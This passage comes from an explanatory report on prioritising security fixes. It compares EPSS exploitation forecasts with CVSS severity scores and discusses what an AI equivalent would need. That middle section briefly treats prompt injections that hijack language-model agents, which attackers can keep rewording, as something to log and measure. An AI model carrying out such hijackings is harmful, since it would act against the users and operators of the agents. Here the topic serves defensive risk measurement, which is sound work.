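A team using EPSS could cover the same share of exploited flaws with about an eighth of the repairs. EPSS's probabilities were also accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Low scores are easier to get when exploitation is rare. Even so, EPSS did clearly better than a forecaster who gave every flaw the same 4% chance, which would have scored about 0.04.

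The people who build EPSS ran this test, and their later results point the same way. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the fourth version covered roughly as many exploited flaws as a CVSS cut-off of 7, while requiring repairs to 6% of flaws instead of 50.7%. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version in June 2026. On a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1, the fifth version scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth on the same data.

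An outside test gave more mixed results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, looked at each flaw 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5% by each method, and counted how many of those later entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Of the 40 flaws published between March and December 2025 that entered the catalogue, EPSS version 4 selected 16 and CVSS selected five. Of the 11 from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS selected three and CVSS four. Both methods missed more than half of the exploited flaws in each period.

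A tie-break determined most of the CVSS selections. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled them in order of publication. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught nine of the 40, still well short of EPSS. In early 2026, the CVSS result could have been anywhere from one to five depending on the tie-break, so that comparison doesn't favour either method. A team that treats all its Critical AI findings as equal has the same problem, because something other than the score then determines what it repairs.

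EPSS covers only part of likelihood and leaves out impact. It estimates the chance that sensors detect exploitation somewhere in the world, not the chance that attackers succeed against one company. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for a company's own safeguards and that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or code. Defenders often combine EPSS with CVSS severity, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* suggests using it to help answer SSVC's question about exploitation.

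### What an AI version of EPSS would need

An AI equivalent would first need a way to tell which incidents involve the same failure. NVIDIA argues that AI models generally fall outside the purpose of CVE identifiers, with deliberately poisoned models as a possible exception. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms received CVE identifiers. They found that one broad flaw, which lets attackers make a model misclassify its input, would get the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 because somebody might use the algorithm in a car. They also expected that a simple scan wouldn't let companies detect affected systems. For a language model, a useful record would have to name the attack, the model version, the agent's tools and its safeguards.

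The second requirement is a record of outcomes. Most EPSS sensors look for known patterns in network traffic, so they miss attacks for which nobody has written a pattern. This would be a bigger problem for prompt injections, which attackers can keep rewording. The companies that run models and agents have better evidence in their logs, but they would have to share it in a common format. They would also need to count failed attacks to estimate a success rate, and record the damage each successful attack caused to estimate harm. EPSS doesn't record damage even for ordinary software.

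Failures like C need different data, because there is no attack to detect. Companies would have to count runs and check a random sample of them for errors.

The records would also go out of date quickly. EPSS can use a year of data because a software flaw stays the same until it is patched, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Forecasts would have to rely on features that carry over between models, such as whether an attack is public, what the agent can do, and how often the attack succeeded in tests, both with one attempt and with many.

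All of this can start with a small system. The first version of EPSS used 16 features, fitted in a spreadsheet, and did better than CVSS. A few large providers could begin with a similar model for hijacked agents and publish how its forecasts turned out.

### Whether quantified methods lead to better repairs

The EPSS results are good evidence that forecasts trained on outcomes can find the software flaws attackers will use better than severity scores can, but weak evidence that quantified methods in general lead to better repairs. CVSS base scores measure severity, so it isn't surprising that they predict exploitation badly. Neither study measured how much money the repairs saved or how much harm they prevented, and neither compared a risk matrix with an estimate of expected harm. Both also concern ordinary software rather than stochastic failures.

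Like risk matrices, some other methods lack tests of whether they improve decisions. The Software Engineering Institute, which CERT/CC belongs to, describes SSVC as testable and lists further tests of its decision trees as future work. SaferAI's models of harm from cyberattacks haven't yet been compared with later losses. The four-finding example doesn't provide such a test either, because it assumes the estimates are right without showing whether real teams would get them right.

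The risk analyst Douglas Hubbard is more critical of scores. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* quotes him as saying that common scoring methods are "borderline or worthless" and may lead to worse decisions than unaided judgement. In a comment below the post, Hubbard adds that even useless methods have a strong placebo effect, because their users become convinced that they work. That is a good reason to discount users' satisfaction with risk matrices, but it applies equally to simulations.

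Hubbard accepts some scores. The post describes research by Robyn Dawes in which simple weighted scores beat the intuition of clinicians, who were good at spotting the important factors but bad at combining them. Those scores used real observations, and researchers checked them against what happened to the patients. Checking a method against outcomes may therefore matter more than whether it produces a score or a sum of money.

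A company can collect some of this evidence itself. It can rank the same findings by score and by expected harm, note where the two lists would lead to different repairs, and record the losses from whatever it leaves unrepaired. A repaired fault causes no further losses, but the company can preserve the unrepaired version in a test environment and keep attacking it. After a few years it would know which list had put the costly faults nearer the top.

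### When a coarse score is enough

Many decisions don't need this work. If one fault costs a few hundred dollars a year and another costs millions, almost any sensible score will rank them correctly. A well-built scale can also guarantee the right order for some pairs of risks. Suppose each level on both scales covers a tenfold range, and the team adds the two levels. Expected harm within one cell can then vary a hundredfold, so two risks whose sums differ by at least two are always ranked correctly, but a difference of one could be misleading. This guarantee holds only if the ratings are correct, no category is open-ended, and all the likelihoods refer to the same unit and period. The email company broke the last condition when it rated C per run and the attacks per attempt.

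Coarse scores are also useful for a first sorting. A team with 300 findings can't write down ranges for all of them, but it can quickly pick 30 that deserve a closer look. It should use a low cutoff and keep any finding with a very high impact, a very large number of runs or a poorly known failure rate, whatever its score. Without those exceptions, the team would drop C and D first.

Finally, some faults are so quick to fix that ranking them is a waste of time. If two people need an afternoon to estimate a fault's expected harm and one of them could remove the fault in an hour, they should just remove it. In an email agent, this might mean deleting an unused tool or withdrawing access to a folder the agent never needs. They should still run the usual tests afterwards, because a small change to an agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour on other tasks.
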